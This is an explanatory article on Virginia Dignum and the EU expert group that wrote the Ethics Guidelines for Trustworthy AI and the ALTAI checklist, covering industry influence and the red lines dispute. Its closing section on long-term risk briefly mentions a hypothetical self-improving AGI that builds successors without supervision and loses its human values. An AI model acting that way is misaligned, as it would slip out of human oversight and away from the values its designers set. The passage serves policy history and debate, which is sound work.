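# Virginia Dignum and the EU High-Level Expert Group on AI: the making and influence of "Trustworthy AI"

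## What was the expert group, and what did Virginia Dignum bring to it?

The European Commission, the European Union's executive arm, set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018 as an independent advisory group. Its 52 members came from universities, companies and civil society. Over two years they wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, a set of policy and investment recommendations, and a checklist for organisations to assess their own AI systems. "Trustworthy AI" is the group's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. Virginia Dignum, one of the members, is a Dutch-Portuguese computer scientist known for her work on "responsible AI", which places responsibility on the people and institutions that build and use AI systems.

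### Strategy, selection and mandate

The expert group's ethics work was part of an industrial programme from the start. The group's job was to help carry out the Commission's strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, published on 25 April 2018. At the group's first meeting, in Brussels on 27 June, the Commission official Khalil Rouhana set out the strategy's three pillars: more industrial capacity and uptake of AI, preparation for the social and economic changes it would bring, and a suitable ethical and legal framework. Rouhana also named a goal of €20 billion a year in AI funding after 2020, according to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018).

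Recruitment had begun before the strategy came out. The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, which opened on 9 March 2018, provided for up to 30 members. The Commission received nearly 500 applications and chose 52 members, as it announced on 14 June in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). All were unpaid. Some sat as individuals, with a duty to act independently and in the public interest, while others represented an organisation or a shared interest. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019), himself a member, counted 23 members from companies, a share that critics later attacked.

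The Commission asked the group to write ethics guidelines and policy recommendations, and to steer the European AI Alliance, an online forum that anyone could join. About a thousand people had signed up to the forum by the group's first meeting, and membership later passed 4,000, but far fewer took part actively. Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI, reported in *First workshop of the High-Level Expert Group on AI* that the Commission asked the forum for views on five topics before the workshop, in September 2018, and received 40 replies. The public consultation on the draft guidelines drew over 500 comments by 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018).

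The group's documents were soft law, meaning guidance that is not legally binding. According to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the Commission had stated in its call for applications that the documents would not commit it to any follow-up, and its register of expert groups classed this one as "informal" and "temporary". The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) likewise stated that it was not an official Commission document, had no legal force, and was meant neither to replace regulation nor to deter it. Binding rules came only in 2024, with the EU's AI Act.

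### How the members wrote, and what they published

The group's procedure makes it hard to trace any one member's influence. Under the *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, members aimed for consensus. If they had to vote, a simple majority decided, and dissenters could attach their reasons. Two working groups prepared the two documents, but the whole group had to adopt both, and its deliberations were confidential. The published draft carried a notice that it did not affect members' individual positions on specific points. Membership is therefore weak evidence that someone agreed with any given sentence.

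The group did most of its writing in subgroups, each with two "rapporteurs", members who organised a section and collected its text. At the meeting of 8 November (European Commission, *AI HLEG Meeting*, 2018), the organisers said they needed more written contributions. They told every member to join the core writing teams of two subgroups, and each subgroup to put questions to the AI Alliance.

The group had little time. The Commission had originally wanted draft guidelines by the summer of 2018, but the group published them a week before Christmas. According to the schedule in Metzinger's slides, the members then had less than seven weeks between the close of the consultation and the planned delivery of a final text on 20 March 2019, with meetings on four of those days.

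The group's publications were:

- **18 December 2018:** the draft Ethics Guidelines, with a separate paper on the definition of AI.
- **8 April 2019:** the final Ethics Guidelines, which list seven requirements for AI systems, and the final definition paper.
- **26 June 2019:** the Policy and Investment Recommendations, 33 in number, addressed to EU institutions and member states.
- **July 2020:** the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), the self-assessment checklist.
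- **23 July 2020:** the Sectoral Considerations, on how to apply the recommendations in the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing.

The last two came out of a one-year extension, which the European Commission granted after the AI Alliance's first assembly in June 2019 so that the group could test its guidelines in practice. The group opened a trial of the checklist in the Ethics Guidelines on the day it released the recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *Two New Developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019) reported. Organisations sent in feedback on using it until 1 December 2019, and the members revised the checklist into ALTAI.

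### Dignum's route to the group

Dignum had worked on AI since the mid-1980s, first in industry. In *Virginia Dignum on Engineers, Values and Giving the Public A Voice* (2022), an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, she recalled a job at a large Dutch insurance company that was introducing expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The systems changed how the staff worked, sometimes for the better and sometimes in ways that troubled her, and she dates her interest in the social effects of AI to that job.

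She returned to research in the early 2000s and received her doctorate from Utrecht University in 2004 for work on multi-agent systems, in which autonomous programs cooperate or compete in a shared environment. In her thesis, she developed a formal model of how such agents interact within an organisation, and in related work she added social structure and norms to the model. The central question of this research, how to specify what an agent may and must do among others, also applies readily to rules for AI in society.

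A second strand of her work came from design. "Design for Values", closely related to value-sensitive design, is a family of methods for turning abstract values into something engineers can build and check. Dignum (2022), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, divides the process into three activities. Designers identify the values at stake with the people the system will affect. They decide how to settle moral questions, for instance by an algorithm, by leaving control to the user, or by regulation. Then they link each value to formal requirements and concrete functions. Fairness shows why it is difficult to get from a value to a working function. In *The AI agenda*, an interview with the Swedish research institute RISE, Dignum pointed out that fairness can mean equal access to resources or equal access to opportunities, which can lead to very different results. She does not think any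 method can guarantee a system free of conflict with human values. She asks designers to make such choices openly and explain them.

Dignum was at Delft University of Technology when the Commission appointed her and the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe, who worked in the same faculty, according to TU Delft's *Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe appointed in new High-Level Expert Group* (2018). Later in 2018 Dignum moved to Umeå University in Sweden as a professor. She also founded ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, with van Wynsberghe and a third member of the group, Catelijne Muller.

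### Responsible AI and its three principles

Dignum's 2019 book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* appeared while the group was still active. Her 2022 text, written after the group had disbanded, summarises her position. She describes AI as a "socio-technical ecosystem" made up of software and the people who commission it, feed it data, run it and live with its results. She holds that only the people in that ecosystem can bear responsibility. She rejects the idea that responsible AI means giving machines some responsibility of their own, because that would let organisations avoid theirs. In her view, using AI demands more responsibility from people, including for the decision to use it at all.

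This position consists of three principles: accountability, responsibility and transparency. A lender that uses machine learning to score loan applicants can illustrate all three.

Accountability concerns the system's results and the principles that guide its dealings with people. If the lender turns an applicant down, it must be able to explain and justify the refusal. Responsibility concerns how much the system is allowed to decide. Whoever chose to let software decide loan applications remains responsible for that choice, even when a clerk tells the applicant "sorry, the system says so", Dignum's phrase for the easy way out. Transparency covers how the system learns and adapts, and the choices behind it. The lender should be open about the data it used and the idea of fairness it built into the system.

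Dignum wants researchers to aim for transparency rather than performance. In the podcast she argued that if experts cannot tell why a system recommends a particular credit score, court decision or diagnosis, people should think hard before using it. Some people in the expert group's circle disagreed. At the September 2018 workshop, some participants objected that we should not ask more of machines than we ask of doctors, and that safety guarantees could justify trust in a system whose workings users do not understand in detail. Others questioned whether transparency is a value at all or only a tool for protecting other values. The disagreement is about whether good evidence of how a system behaves can replace an explanation of a single decision. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal often needs that explanation, which supports Dignum's position. Her position is weaker where a well-tested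 but opaque system would make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces.

Her premise about control is also open to question. She calls AI systems tools that are "fully under the control and responsibility of their owners or users", but acknowledges in the next sentence that their potential autonomy and ability to learn require special care in design. Her argument depends only on owners being responsible, and an owner can be fully responsible, legally or morally, for a system they don't fully control in practice.

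Parts of this outlook appear in the group's early discussions. The European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018) reports that some experts held that trust concerns the application of AI and not AI itself, "since AI is but a tool", and that some preferred "trustworthy" to "trusted", the word then in use. The group adopted "trustworthy", and its December draft has "Trustworthy AI" in the title. Dignum may have made either point, but the Commission's note-takers did not name the speakers, and neither idea was hers alone.

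### The AI4People framework

A more definite link is a 2018 paper that Dignum co-wrote with the philosopher Luciano Floridi and eleven others. It set out the ethical framework of AI4People, a European forum on the social impact of AI. They compared six existing sets of principles for AI and found that most of the content fitted four principles long familiar from medical ethics: beneficence (AI should do good), non-maleficence (it should do no harm), autonomy (people keep the power to decide, including what to delegate to a machine) and justice (benefits and burdens should be shared fairly).

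The authors added a fifth principle, explicability, which requires that people can understand how a system works and that somebody answers for what it does. For example, a patient diagnosed by an AI system should be able to learn how the system reached the diagnosis and whom to hold to account if it is wrong. Explicability largely overlaps with Dignum's transparency and accountability.

The expert group used the same five principles, under the same names, in its draft of December 2018. It kept four in the final Ethics Guidelines: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. A footnote there cites the AI4People paper. Floridi, Raja Chatila and Francesca Rossi, who co-wrote the framework, also sat on the expert group with Dignum. The AI4People summit took place in Brussels in the same week as the group's November meeting, as DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital in Practice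 Programme* (2018) noted.

The footnote is good evidence that the framework reached the text, but much weaker evidence that Dignum introduced it. Any of the four could have done so, and Floridi was the lead author. The section on core values also had other rapporteurs, van Wynsberghe and the law professor Nicolas Petit.

### Her drafting tasks

Dignum was asked to draft the section of the guidelines on the "Implementation of Trusted AI" with one other member. The slides for the European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018) in Helsinki on 8 and 9 October list "Virginia & Jean-François" as the section's rapporteurs. The minutes of the first meeting list only one member with each first name: Dignum and Jean-François Gagné, then head of the Canadian company Element AI. The agenda for the European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018) of 8 November lists the same pair.

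Their section had to explain how people who develop or use AI can put values and principles into effect. The October outline grouped the methods by stage: design beforehand, auditability while the system runs, and traceability afterwards. This was close to Dignum's field, since Design for Values addresses the same problem. The second chapter of the December draft, "Realising Trustworthy AI", matches the section in subject. It lists ten requirements, later reduced to seven, and the technical and organisational methods for meeting them. No published record shows which sentences, if any, Dignum wrote, and after October the text went through two more rounds of drafting, a public consultation and adoption by all the members.

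Dignum's second assignment was on the recommendations, where she and Muller were rapporteurs for the "citizen engagement" subgroup. In October the organisers remarked that contributors had shown "only low interest" in the subgroup and proposed renaming it "AI for the good of EU citizens".

When the final Ethics Guidelines came out, Dignum said in ALLAI's *EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI presented at the EU Digital Day* that "together, we are responsible for the impact of AI". She praised the guidelines for offering "concrete practical handles for organisations, policy makers and the public in general", but did not claim to have written any particular passage.

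## What do the guidelines ask of an AI system, and how does the checklist test it?

The "practical handles" that Dignum praised are in the last of the Ethics Guidelines' three chapters. In the first chapter the group derives four ethical principles from fundamental rights, and in the second it turns them into seven requirements for AI systems. The third breaks each requirement into questions that an organisation can answer about its own system. Many governments and organisations had already issued principles for AI. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group at the Commission, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the members wanted to avoid adding a list that companies could use as "an empty PR-exercise".

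### Lawful, ethical and robust

The group calls an AI system trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. A lawful system complies with all the laws that apply to it, and an ethical one also respects principles and values that the law may not cover. A robust system works reliably, both technically and in its social setting. The group includes robustness because a well-meant system can still do harm. It considers each condition necessary but not sufficient on its own.

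The guidelines cover only the ethical and robust components of trustworthy AI. The European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* points out that they contain no guidance on lawful AI and assume that organisations meet their legal duties. A hospital could therefore work through the whole document and still break data protection law.

The draft of December 2018 had only two components. The first, "ethical purpose", combined fundamental rights, existing regulation and ethical principles, and the second was technical robustness. Many commenters objected that the draft mixed up law and ethics and, at worst, invited ethics washing, the use of ethical commitments to delay or avoid binding law. Smuha reports that the group responded by setting up a small "legal task force" to remove the confusion from the text, and the first component was split into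 two.

Other commenters objected to the word "trustworthy", arguing that trust exists between people. The members kept the word but added a paragraph explaining that it applies to the people and processes around a system as well as to the software. On this reading, even an accurate credit-scoring model is not trustworthy if the bank that runs it ignores complaints.

### From fundamental rights to four principles

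The group started from the EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. It picked out five families of rights that matter most for AI: human dignity; individual freedom; democracy, justice and the rule of law; equality, non-discrimination and solidarity; and citizens' rights, such as access to public documents.

In its draft, the AI HLEG gave an example of how to derive a practical requirement from a right. Respect for human dignity means every person has inherent worth, so people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. To make such choices about an AI system, they need enough information to agree or refuse, so autonomy requires informed consent. There was a precedent in the Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention, which derived rules for biology and medicine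 from human rights in a similar way.

Starting from rights also gave 52 people from very different professions some common ground. The members argued that companies would face less uncertainty under norms that Europe had applied for decades. But the Charter is mainly addressed to public authorities, while the guidelines are meant for private companies as well, so for many of the guidelines' readers the rights serve as moral standards rather than direct legal duties.

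The final text has four principles:

- **Respect for human autonomy.** People who deal with an AI system must keep control over their own decisions. The system should not coerce, deceive or manipulate them.
- **Prevention of harm.** AI systems should neither cause harm nor make it worse. Vulnerable people need particular attention, as do situations where one side has more power or information, such as between employers and workers.
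- **Fairness.** This has a substantive side, which concerns unfair bias and the distribution of benefits and costs, and a procedural side: people must be able to contest a decision and obtain redress.
- **Explicability.** Organisations should be open about what a system can do and what it is for, and should explain its decisions to the people affected as far as possible.

The words "as far as possible" allow for opaque systems, the subject of a dispute at the group's first workshop. When nobody can explain why a model produced a particular result, the group accepts other safeguards, such as good records and independent audits, and wants more of them where a mistake would do more damage. This is more permissive than Dignum's own preference for transparency over performance.

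Principles can also conflict. The group's example is predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. It may prevent harm, but it does so through surveillance that restricts people's freedom. The draft stated that there was "no set way" to deal with such trade-offs, and commenters asked for more help. The members added a section on trade-offs to the final text. Organisations should identify the conflict, reason about it using evidence, document their choice and keep it under review, and whoever makes the choice must answer for it. Some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be traded off. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form".

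The group did not rank the principles, so two careful teams could weigh the same policing system differently and both follow the guidelines. But the procedure provides a written reason that an auditor or a court can examine later.

### The seven requirements

The second chapter turns the principles into seven requirements that apply throughout a system's life. The table lists them, as summarised in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), next to the ten requirements in the draft, matched by subject.

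| Requirement | What it covers | Closest match in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, informed decisions by users, human supervision | Respect for human autonomy; governance of AI autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accurate and reproducible results | Robustness; safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Protection of personal data, data quality, control over access | Respect for privacy; data governance |
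| Transparency | Traceable data and decisions, explanations suited to the listener, notice that one is dealing with AI | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoidance of unfair bias, access for people with disabilities, participation of those affected | Non-discrimination; design for all |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, other living beings, effects on society and democracy | None |
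| Accountability | Audits, reports of negative effects, documented trade-offs, redress | Accountability |

Human oversight, part of the first requirement, can take three forms. Suppose a hospital uses software to sort X-rays by urgency. With a human in the loop, a doctor can intervene in every decision, for example by confirming each ranking before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, doctors help design the system, then monitor it as it runs and step in when something looks wrong. A human in command monitors the system's overall effects, including social and legal ones, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

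Human intervention in every decision, the first form, is often impossible or undesirable, for instance where a system acts in milliseconds, so the group did not treat it as the ideal. The group's general rule is that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

### What else changed between draft and final text

The most visible change to the principles was the loss of beneficence, the AI4People principle that AI should do good. According to Smuha, it was one of the most controversial points in the group, and members' views on it often did not divide along the lines of industry, academia and civil society. A duty to do good is harder to check than a duty to avoid harm, because it is not obvious how much good a system such as a spam filter must do. Much of what the draft listed under beneficence, such as sustainability and the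 protection of democracy, moved to the requirement of societal and environmental well-being in the final text, the only requirement with no match among the original ten.

Commenters also thought the draft's slogan, "Trustworthy AI made in Europe", was too narrow. They wanted the framework to cover all AI used in Europe, including systems built elsewhere. Others asked for closer links between the chapters and more attention to context, and the members tried to provide both. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* describes the final guidelines as "more streamlined" than the draft, with more detail on existing legislation and on conflicts between requirements.

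Some commenters found the draft too negative about AI, and others found it too optimistic. The sharpest division was over longer-term risks, which the members debated until the last hour of their final meeting before adoption. That argument, and another over "red lines" for unacceptable uses, later became public. All the members eventually signed the guidelines, and none attached a dissenting opinion.

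### How the pilot list became ALTAI

The members had less confidence in the third chapter. They had planned to test its questions on a few real uses of AI before publishing the final guidelines, but did not have time. They published the list as a pilot version and proposed that the Commission organise a trial. Smuha writes that the members agreed that the same principles and requirements should apply to all AI systems, but did not believe that one way of implementing them would suit every case.

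More than 300 organisations had expressed interest by the time the trial opened in June 2019, according to the International Institute of Communications (2019), and the Commission later counted more than 350 participants. The group collected feedback through an online survey, with separate questionnaires for technical and non-technical people, and through examples of good practice that anyone could post on the AI Alliance forum. It also held fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies, according to DataEthics.eu's *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*. Survey participants had volunteered, so they probably cared more about AI ethics than the average company did. Their complaints about the list therefore carry more weight, since less committed users would presumably have found it even harder to use.

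Their criticism concerned whether organisations could feasibly complete the list, what it contained, how it was structured, and how it related to existing rules and good practice. According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the members shortened the list, removed overlapping questions, made the wording more consistent, and used fewer adjectives that readers could interpret differently. They also let users skip questions that an earlier answer had made irrelevant, and separated legal obligations from recommendations, a distinction that had been weak in the draft guidelines too.

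The group presented the finished checklist, ALTAI, on 17 July 2020 as a document and a prototype web tool. The group's vice-chair and his team at University College Cork built the web tool, according to AI4Europe's *ALTAI assessment tool*.

ALTAI has seven sections, one for each requirement. Before starting on them, an organisation should assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. The High-Level Expert Group's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends a mixed team of developers, data scientists, lawyers, managers, purchasing staff and the front-line employees who will use the system. Some of the web tool's questions collect a description of the system, some trigger recommendations, and others ask the team to rate its own compliance with a requirement. At the end the tool draws a chart of these ratings and lists its recommendations, which only the organisation can see. The group does not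 guarantee that a system assessed in this way meets the requirements.

In the draft guidelines, the expert group had promised a way for organisations to formally endorse the final version. When ALTAI came out, companies still had no self-certification scheme or other formal way to show that they followed it, as Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) noted. They could also add or ignore questions to suit their sector.

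### An invented example: housing benefit

A hypothetical city can show what the questions reveal and what they miss. The city uses software to score 10,000 applications for a housing benefit, and rejects applicants with low scores. Group A has 7,500 applicants and group B has 2,500. In both groups 80% are eligible, which makes 6,000 people in A and 2,000 in B. The system wrongly rejects 1% of the eligible applicants in A and 3% of those in B. For simplicity, assume it also correctly rejects everyone who is not eligible.

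An eligible applicant in B is three times as likely as one in A to lose the benefit by mistake, even though each group has 60 wrongful rejections. At A's error rate, B would have had 20. A manager who looks only at the totals will see 120 mistakes among 8,000 eligible applicants, or 1.5%, divided equally between the groups.

A careful team answering ALTAI's questions on fairness would find this gap. The questions cover whether the team has tested the system on particular groups, whether it monitors for bias throughout the system's life, and whether it measures fairness in numbers. The team must also consider which definition of fairness it uses, which alternatives it looked at, and whether it consulted the people affected.

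The result depends heavily on how the team defines fairness. The system does well if fairness means similar approval rates, because it approves 79.2% of applicants in A and 77.6% in B. It does badly if fairness means that eligible people should face the same risk of rejection. A team that picked the first definition could truthfully answer that it had measured fairness and found only a small difference. To measure fairness under either definition, the city has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and that may be sensitive personal data. The expert group had warned in its draft that correcting bias can conflict with privacy.

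For **oversight**, the city has to state which of the three forms it uses. It could put a caseworker in the loop to review all 2,120 rejections, which would take 530 hours at fifteen minutes each, to find the 120 mistakes. Caseworkers who trust the score will find fewer, and ALTAI has a question on such over-reliance. With an official on the loop, the city could instead track error rates by group every month. Staff would have to recheck a sample of rejections by hand, because the system's records do not show which ones were wrong. The people in command could suspend the software, or let it approve applications but leave every rejection to staff. ALTAI also has questions about training for the people who supervise the system and a procedure for stopping it safely.

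**Redress**, which comes under accountability, means that the city should have built in a way for people to challenge a decision and have it corrected. Suppose it has an appeals office, and half of the wrongly rejected applicants in A appeal successfully but only a fifth of those in B, perhaps because the rejection letter comes in only one language. That leaves 30 people in A and 48 in B without a benefit they are entitled to, or 0.5% and 2.4% of the eligible applicants. The appeals office has helped both groups, and the city can answer "yes" to the question about redress, but the remaining error rate in B is now almost five times that in A.

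ALTAI gives the city several chances to discover the gap, but it sets no limit on how large the gap may be. The team rates its own performance, and another city with the same error rates might rate itself higher or lower. There is a reasonable case for leaving out a pass mark, since a difference of two percentage points matters far more in housing benefit than in music recommendations. But without one, the city can complete the checklist, record the gap and carry on as before. Because the results are confidential, the rejected applicants may never learn of the gap. Whether it amounts to unlawful discrimination is a separate legal question.

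### Experience with ALTAI

People who have worked with the checklist tend to find it useful but incomplete. In *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues draw on their work with AI teams and organisations at the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia. They consider ALTAI suitable as the core of an ethics assessment but propose three extensions, because in several areas it needs support from other tools and methods. Their position paper does not include a controlled comparison of teams with and without the checklist.

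A working group from six research projects found that small companies, and even large ones, often struggle to put ALTAI into practice and adapt it to their own sector, according to AI4Europe's *ALTAI assessment tailoring approach*. The group drew on its projects' experience, surveys of ALTAI users and published research to write a guide with fuller explanations, suggested tools and worked cases. Its finding suggests that the revision after the pilot did not fully make the list practical to use. Organisations can adapt the list, but they have to do that work themselves. If they buy a finished system, only the supplier may be able to answer questions about its training data and design.

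For public bodies, the ETAPAS project's *European trustworthy AI assessment methodologies* compares ALTAI with the project's own framework and identifies specific uses for each. It recommends beginning the assessment at the design stage, tailoring it to the sector, involving the system's end users, making sure the results are reliable and monitoring them over time. In the housing example, the last two recommendations would require the city to recheck rejections regularly and compare the two groups' error rates, whatever rating it had given itself at the start.

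## Did industry weaken the guidelines, and what part did Dignum play?

Neither the guidelines nor ALTAI lists any AI applications that nobody should build. The group had planned to include such a list, but two of its members have said that industry representatives blocked it. Neither member mentions Dignum when describing this. She and Luciano Floridi reportedly threatened to leave the group during a separate dispute over long-term risks from AI. That dispute divided the academics, so the group's conflicts were not only between industry and ethicists.

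### How much of the group was industry?

In *No red lines*, a 2019 article published in English by the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies among the group's 52. Including trade associations, business held 26 seats, or half. The journalists also counted ten consumer and civil-rights groups but only four ethicists.

EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) gives a different figure, 26 of 56. Turnover probably explains the difference. Breton (2022), then the EU commissioner for the internal market, told the European Parliament that the Commission had replaced departing members from a reserve list and that the group ended with 50, so 56 may be the total number of people who ever served. Ten of the final 50 came from outside business and academia, four from public authorities and six from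 civil society. Business held between 44% and 50% of the seats, depending on the date and the method of counting.

Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that the group was "too industry-dominated". Three members, for example, had links to the software company SAP: its own AI expert, the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic specialist in data protection. EUobserver reported that the European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only after one of its member unions withdrew. It also reported, from internal documents, that the Commission had originally planned for more civil society experts and fewer from companies.

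EUobserver found at least nine academics and civil society representatives in the group whose institutions had funding links to large technology companies. Floridi's laboratory at Oxford received money from Google and Microsoft, and in 2019 he joined a Google advisory council, which Google cancelled a week after announcing it. He said funders had no influence on his research or his advice. EUobserver's list also includes TU Delft, where Dignum worked when the Commission appointed her, though she left for Umeå the same year. A university's funding is very weak evidence of what one professor thinks.

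Seat counts don't show who won the arguments. Smuha points out that the group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no camp could impose its views on the others. But consensus also gives power to anyone prepared to walk out, and industry had more of that power than most because the guidelines were voluntary and companies were supposed to apply them. Industry didn't always prevail. Members told EUobserver that Google's representative proposed copying part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the text, and that others refused.

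### The red lines

The group had asked the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out whatever their benefits. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Bergmann held several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

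According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document. He told EUobserver that Ala-Pietilä instructed him to take out any reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry representatives said, "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." Pachl said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on this to Klöver and Fanta.

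The two accounts support each other and come from members with different constituencies. But both members were on the losing side, and Bonefeld-Dahl did not respond to EUobserver's request for comment either. Smuha observed that the most controversial arguments often cut across stakeholder groups, but her examples are beneficence and artificial general intelligence, so this doesn't contradict their accounts. Company members did not all agree, given that Bergmann helped to write the list. Metzinger himself later described a different kind of disagreement over autonomous weapons. In *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview with the German university magazine *Forschung & Lehre*, he recalled that many members wanted restrictions while others preferred to leave the matter to national governments.

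The members had backed away from red lines before they published any text. In the December 2018 draft, the AI HLEG used the milder heading "critical concerns" and noted that members had not agreed on how far the listed uses were a concern.

The final guidelines still treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, so Metzinger's verdict that "there are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document" is wrong if taken literally. In his slides from March 2019, available from the European Parliament, Metzinger acknowledged that some situations allow no acceptable trade-off, directly below his complaint that no non-negotiable red lines remain. The guidelines still list citizen scoring, covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons as critical concerns.

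But he was right about specific uses. A red line would have barred a city from scoring its residents' moral character. Under the guidelines, the city has to judge for itself whether its project violates human dignity or some other absolute right. The group came close to a ban in the draft, writing that "citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", but the matching paragraph of the final text has no equivalent. Even the draft was inconsistent, since its section on scoring objected mainly to scores without consent, proportion or a legitimate purpose, and recommended that people should ideally be able to opt out.

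### Ethics washing, and the replies

Metzinger saw the loss of the red lines as part of a wider pattern of "ethics washing". He argued that companies can delay laws that would disrupt their business by prolonging the debate on ethics. He thought governments practised ethics washing too, by setting up commissions instead of writing rules.

Klöver and Fanta report that the group's members stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because they feared that the ethics guidelines would be late. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting the policy recommendations, and Bonefeld-Dahl's association saw little need for stricter laws. But the group published the recommendations in June 2019, the Commission's deadline, so the pause can't have gained industry much time.

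Smuha answers that criticism of the guidelines' voluntary status is misdirected. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, expert groups cannot make law, and the same members later recommended that the EU explore binding rules for the critical concerns. The AI Act of 2024 is strong evidence that the guidelines did not replace regulation. It doesn't show what individual companies had hoped for, and lobbying continued while the law was being drafted. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) treats the expert group as one of the channels through which large technology companies influenced the Commission.

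Bonefeld-Dahl defended the group's mixed membership in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), a statement issued the day the group's guidelines were published. She called the result a "breakthrough" because it came from people of all backgrounds, and argued that companies and governments needed concrete guidance they could try out before the group finalised it. She had a point, because the group wanted its checklist to work in practice, and people who build and sell AI systems know things about them that philosophers may not. But she was also co-rapporteur for the assessment list, so a trade association helped to write the questions that its members would answer about themselves.

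Metzinger's overall judgement was less hostile than his complaints suggest. In an article written in the week of publication and excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and "a compromise of which I am not proud". But he also called them the best in the world on the subject and wrote that the United States and China had nothing comparable. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes another passage, in which Metzinger called the text's basis in European fundamental values "excellent" and its selection of abstract principles at least acceptable. He objected that the members had destroyed the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies.

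Metzinger had interests of his own. He represented the European University Association, and he wanted an eighth of the planned AI investment to go to a European ethics hub and a teaching network across all the continent's universities. He also conceded in 2021 that industry had one good argument against high ethical standards, which was that research might move to countries with lower ones.

He also objected to the phrase "trustworthy AI", which he called "conceptual nonsense". He argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that an untrustworthy company or government with good, robust AI will behave unethically more effectively. The group's broad definition deals with this example because it includes the people and processes around a system, so a dishonest company's AI is not trustworthy however well it works. That definition is also close to Dignum's description of AI as a socio-technical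 ecosystem. But no definition can answer his political complaint that the phrase was decoration for an investment strategy, and companies could use the label without any outside check.

### The dispute over long-term risk

In the December draft, the AI HLEG included a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns". The members described these as speculative, with a probability that might be very low and a potential harm that might be very high. They gave three examples:

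- **Artificial consciousness**, meaning AI systems that have subjective experiences. Such systems might suffer, possibly in large numbers, and people might have to grant them rights.
- **Artificial moral agents**, which would reach moral judgements by themselves and act on them. They could make it harder to keep responsibility in human hands.
- **Self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI)**, a system with general rather than specialised abilities that develops more powerful successors without supervision. Even if its designers had carefully given it human values, nothing would guarantee that the values survived the process.

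The draft recommended spending resources on reducing uncertainty about such risks. It also stated that the members disagreed about the subsection, and the group asked the public for views. The responses were as divided as the group, according to Smuha.

The final guidelines kept only a short paragraph and a footnote from the section, though Klöver and Fanta wrote that it had "disappeared completely". In the paragraph, the group describes AI development as still "domain-specific", accepts that one can hypothesise long-term concerns, and calls for regular assessment of them. In footnote 76, it lists AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence and transformative AI as examples that some people would give, and adds that many others think them unrealistic. The members cut the call for resources and the explanation of each danger.

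According to Klöver and Fanta, Dignum and Floridi "had threatened to withdraw if the concerns remained in the document". The article draws on interviews with Metzinger and other members, but the journalists don't identify who told them about the threat, and they print no response from Dignum or Floridi. Smuha confirms that the argument was fierce and lasted until the end, but doesn't mention a threat. Neither does Häggström, who worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not adopt. The claim therefore rests on one article. It is plausible, but it doesn't quite fit the outcome, because the concerns remained in a reduced form and both academics signed. Perhaps the compromise satisfied them, or they had objected only to the longer version.

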